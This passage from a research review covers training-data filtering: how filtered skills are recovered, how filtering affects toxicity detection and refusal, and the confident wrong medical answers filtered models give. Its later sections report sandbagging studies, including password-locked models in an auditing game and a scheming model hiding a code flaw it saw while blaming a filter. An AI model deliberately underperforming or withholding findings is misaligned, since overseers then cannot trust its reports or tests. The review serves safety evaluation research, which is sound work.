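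The formula worked without adjustment for chess and for a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of capital cities, but it had to be adjusted to fit the results for the other skills. When the researchers filtered whole subjects out of smaller language models, the share of the text needed for recovery didn't clearly change with model size. So the trend towards easier recovery isn't universal, and the evidence for it comes from skills much simpler than designing a pathogen.

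Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in proteins. Larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but they started so much further behind that they needed more tokens in total. The two studies disagree partly because they set different targets. Marosi and Antal measured the data needed to reach a fixed level of skill. Maiwald and colleagues required each filtered model to match an unfiltered one of the same size, and that target rises as models grow.

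The apparent effect of model size also depends on the unit used to measure recovery. Rathi and Radford reported recovery as a share of pretraining, and they gave their larger models more pretraining text, so the share could fall even if the amount of retraining stayed the same. In Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering, the number of tokens needed fell only slightly between the smallest and largest models, from 0.13 to 0.10 million, but the share of pretraining fell about twelvefold. The computation needed rose about sevenfold, because each token takes more computation to process in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount of text, so their percentages don't have this problem.

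For misuse, a fixed level of skill is a more useful threshold than parity with an unfiltered model, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. If Marosi and Antal's results carry over to dangerous subjects, each new generation of filtered models will need less dangerous data to become useful to an attacker, even as developers correctly report that their filters widen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

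That would make access to the data more important. The biological studies are somewhat encouraging, because knowledge of one group of viruses didn't spread far to others. Evo 2 learned little about a missing genus from its relatives, and when Maiwald and colleagues filtered out some virus families, their models mostly stayed good at the rest. Restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore limit what models that anyone can download and retrain can learn. But as Maiwald and colleagues note, most of the relevant protein data is already public.

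## What an ignorant model and its overseers fail to notice

Withholding knowledge makes a model less useful to scientists and can also make it worse at catching problems. Companies use models to moderate online forums, review code and check the work of other models, and a model can't report a danger it doesn't recognise. Overseers can also have trouble telling a model that lacks knowledge from one that is hiding it.

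### Recognising harmful text

Researchers first studied this with toxic text, such as insults and hate speech. A company that runs an online forum wants a model that can identify such text without writing any. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues removed toxic web pages with filters of varying strictness and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models trained with the strictest filters wrote toxic text least often, but they were also the worst at identifying it. The model that identified it best was trained on data from which the least toxic pages had been removed instead.

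In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same ordinary web pages plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxicity. It also wrote more toxic text when uncorrected, but the usual corrections worked better on it.

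| Toxicity of the model's writing (0–100) | Ordinary pages only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

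entanglement(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and a value of 1 means it shares a direction with another concept. In a very small model, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples. Steering a model away from toxicity should therefore do less damage to unrelated concepts if the model has read enough toxic text to represent it separately.

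The benefit shrank when 4chan text exceeded 10% of the data. The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the other model, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with a broader range of harmful content. They trained one model on unfiltered web pages and another on only the pages their classifier rated safest, then taught both to refuse harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model trained on unfiltered pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the other with 43.8%. They think the second model did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. Adding harmful pages rewritten to explain the dangers lowered the figure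 to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20%. The rise from filtering alone is small, and the safest pages may differ from the rest in other ways, but adding the rewritten pages clearly worked better than leaving harmful content out.

These results may not apply to subjects like virology, because Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering works differently on scientific fields than on behaviours such as rudeness. Rathi and Radford tested this with their medical filters.

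### Refusing what looks unfamiliar

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chatbots to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model did, but not noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

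Oddly, removing medical words from the training data can make a model better at recognising medical questions. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because the model only has to separate text like its training data from text unlike it. "Catheter" and "thrombus" stand out because the model has never learned to use them. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way because most words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, so even a model that has read few insults will find the words familiar.

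This account fits the weaker result for loss masking, which leaves medical words in the text as context, so they aren't entirely new to the model. It may also explain the problem with document filtering, since many of the remaining documents contain a few medical words. The model may have learned enough medicine that the questions aren't unfamiliar, but not enough to recognise the subject. But part of the problem came from how the researchers taught refusal. When they trained the models to output a single special token instead of a written refusal, the model with document filtering rarely refused ordinary requests.

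A model that sorts text by familiarity has no good way to tell apart two subjects that were both removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained probes on the internal activity of their smallest models to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The probes did much worse on models with token filtering than on the unfiltered model or the one with document filtering. Both subjects were probably just unfamiliar text to the token-filtered models. A developer might therefore struggle to teach such a model to answer questions about strokes but refuse questions about contagious diseases. Larger models may distinguish the two subjects better, since they were better at separating medical from non-medical text, but the researchers didn't report running this test on them.

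Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger. A model that treats unfamiliar topics as dangerous would refuse a harmless question about vaccines as readily as a harmful one about viruses. It might also answer a harmful request written entirely in everyday words.

### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

Without refusal training, the filtered models still tried to answer medical questions. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was factually correct, relevant to the question and written in fluent English. Token filtering made correct answers about ten times rarer according to the paper's main text, and up to twenty times rarer according to the caption of its chart. Document filtering reduced correct answers by less. The paper's sample answers include these to a question about how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning caused by a bacterial toxin.

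| Training data | Cause given in the answer |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* |
| Medical documents removed | Other germs, such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, or toxins from fungi |
| Medical tokens masked | Bullying, peer pressure and social media |
| Medical tokens removed | Repeated "cell division" that produces larger cells |

The paper prints 15 answers from filtered models, and none admits to not knowing. One says that diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, then a few sentences later that it can't. Another recommends "regular lung cleaning" to treat lung cancer. Chatbot training had probably taught the models to give a helpful-sounding answer to every question, and filtering removed the facts without changing that tendency.

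Almost any reader would notice that bullying doesn't cause botulism. The answer from the model with document filtering includes real germs and sensible advice against undercooked meat, so someone without medical training would have little reason to doubt it. A weaker filter can therefore leave errors that are harder to spot. A larger model would write more fluently than these small ones, which could make its errors even more convincing.

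A reviewer can't tell much about what caused the answers either. Nonsense suggests that the model couldn't use the relevant knowledge at that moment, but unlearning with RMU also produces nonsense in models that still have the knowledge. A plausible error could come from a filter, from false documents that a developer deliberately added, or from a model that knows the right answer and is withholding it. Refusal training would replace many of the false answers with refusals. This is safer for the user, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

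### When no reviewer has the whole picture

Redaction and compartmentalisation can hide a problem even from a model that would easily recognise it. Suppose a payment record has ten fields, including the name of the employee who approved the payment and the name of the person who received it. Each name looks normal alone, but they belong to the same person, which suggests fraud. To limit leaks, the company shows an AI reviewer only five fields, chosen at random. The first name has a 5 in 10 chance of being among them, and if it is, the second has a 4 in 9 chance. The probability that the reviewer sees both is

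(5 × 4) / (10 × 9) = 20 / 90 ≈ 22%

Five reviewers do much better if the company chooses each one's fields independently. The probability that at least one of them sees both names is

1 − (1 − 2/9)⁵ = 1 − (7/9)⁵ ≈ 72%

If all five reviewers see the same fields, the probability stays at 22%. More reviewers might improve the chance that someone spots the match when both names are visible, but they can't help when one is missing. A company could easily make this mistake by applying the same redaction rules to every reviewer. If those rules always hide the recipient's name, no reviewer will find the fraud.

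The company can do better by planning which fields each reviewer sees. To cover every pair, each field has to appear alongside the other nine. A reviewer who sees a field sees only four others with it, so each field needs at least three reviewers. The ten fields therefore require at least 30 assignments, but five reviewers provide only 25. Six reviewers can cover every pair if the company divides the fields carefully. Each field then goes to three reviewers, compared with an average of 2.5 in the random scheme, so the extra exposure is small.

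*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves more generally that adding a monitor makes a group of monitors more discerning only if the new one can tell apart two cases that none of the others can. The same problem affects misuse, because someone can split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless.

Language models have been surprisingly bad at pooling information, so letting the reviewers talk to one another may help less than it should. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of agents on 65 decisions. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The facts they all share make a hill with a poorly equipped school look worse than two towns, one reached by a bridge and the other through a tunnel. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack. Together, these facts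 show that the river is about to flood the bridge and that a burning truck may have blocked the tunnel, so the hill is the best choice.

Across 15 models, groups of agents that each had only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7%. The agents could use a fact once another agent mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others knew and tended to agree on whatever answer the shared facts suggested. Larger groups did worse. People have the same weakness. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups discuss shared facts much more than facts known to only one member. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts from the start.

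The gap for models is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the shared facts to point to the wrong answer and didn't tell the agents that their information differed. They also kept only the generated tasks that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. Results improved substantially when the agents exchanged information in a more structured way. A developer who divides information among agents should therefore at least tell them that their information differs, and have each one report what only it can see.

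### Telling ignorance from concealment

A model may also fail a test because it is hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A scheming model might sandbag so that its developers release it with fewer safeguards, and a dishonest developer might train a model to sandbag to mislead outside testers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that developers can also cause sandbagging by accident, through shallow unlearning that fails to remove a dangerous ability. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the standard unlearning benchmarks are good at measuring whether a model has stopped showing knowledge but can't confirm that the knowledge is gone.

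Very low scores can reveal that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model that knows nothing about a subject should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so a model that scores 10 probably recognises the right answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A capable model could also avoid detection by aiming for a score of about 25.

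#### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, who mostly work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether experts could detect better concealment. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The password let the researchers confirm these models still had their full abilities. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, this team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

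| Model | What it was | Testers' suspicion, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

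The testers classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model safe to release. They may have exaggerated some of their percentages, because to win they had to report at least 90% suspicion of every sandbagging model.

Yew is the most relevant case for deliberate ignorance. The testers already had a small model that they knew to be honest, and Yew was a copy of it with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, they expected it to be more capable and read its ordinary mistakes as signs of deception. A large model with filtered training data could easily arouse the same suspicion, since it would be strong in most subjects and strangely weak in one.

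The game didn't include a model like that. Its rules barred honest models from scoring more than five percentage points below the models they came from on any test in the game. Taylor and colleagues explain that they needed this rule because nobody can reliably verify that a model has lost an ability. A model that seemed to have lost one might have learned to hide it in certain situations.

#### What further training reveals

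In the second phase, the testers fine-tuned a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, then gave it the rest of the test. One solution contains very little new knowledge, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

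The same training also improved some honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained ten points on a difficult science exam, which helped convince the testers that it was sandbagging. A single example can teach a model how to approach a type of question, even if the model wasn't hiding anything. Most of the models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

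Quick recovery of a skill in training usually suggests hidden knowledge, but a filtered model may be learning the skill quickly for the first time. Marosi and Antal's chemistry models needed only two training steps to learn much of a notation rule they had never trained on.

Slow recovery isn't conclusive either. The sandbagging models in the auditing game had learned a simple rule tied to a password, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons to hide an ability may be harder to expose. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers deliberately created models that resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their biosecurity abilities, while maintaining their performance on unrelated tasks.

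#### Why a failed search proves little

Mahran's theory explains why testing can show that an ability is present more easily than it can show that one is absent. Let P(s) stand for what a system perceives when it receives the input s. Its reply can depend only on what it perceives, so

if P(s) = P(s′), then reply(s) = reply(s′)

A system that can't tell two inputs apart has to treat them the same, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice this if the test includes both. A system that can tell them apart may still treat them the same, just as a chess master can play like a beginner.

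Mahran proves that no test of behaviour can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. So anyone who argues from such tests alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model was cooperating. Real imitations contain mistakes that a sharper tester might catch, so a search could still succeed despite the proof. But Cedar's imitation was also imperfect, and experts who read its answers found nothing suspicious.

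Looking inside the model adds evidence that the model can't control as easily. In the first phase of the game, probes for deception correctly pointed to Cedar, but the testers didn't trust them enough to act on the result. They had some reason for doubt, since the same kind of probe also reacted to Baobab's harmless double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that disabling the attention heads with the largest changes in connectivity recovered more of the suppressed ability and barely affected honest performance. Methods like this can expose hidden knowledge, but a probe that finds nothing doesn't show that knowledge is absent if it can't distinguish the internal states that would reveal it.

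Deliberate ignorance could also give a scheming model an excuse. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability on a test from holding back on work that matters for safety, such as looking for security flaws in code. In the second case, the overseers often don't know the right answer themselves. Suppose a company filters out material on hacking and then uses the model to review code. If the model misses a serious flaw, overseers could attribute the miss to the filter, even if the model saw the flaw and decided not to report it. The same failure would look more suspicious in an unfiltered model of similar ability.

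A developer who filtered the data has a record of what went into training, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The record can't rule out documents that the filter missed or facts that the model inferred, so it is most useful alongside training tests. If it shows that the developer removed a subject early and thoroughly, and the model recovers that subject only slowly, ignorance becomes a more likely explanation than concealment. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct solutions to a test to remove possible sandbagging. Developers of a filtered model would have to do this on a separate copy, because the solutions would teach it some of what they had tried to withhold.
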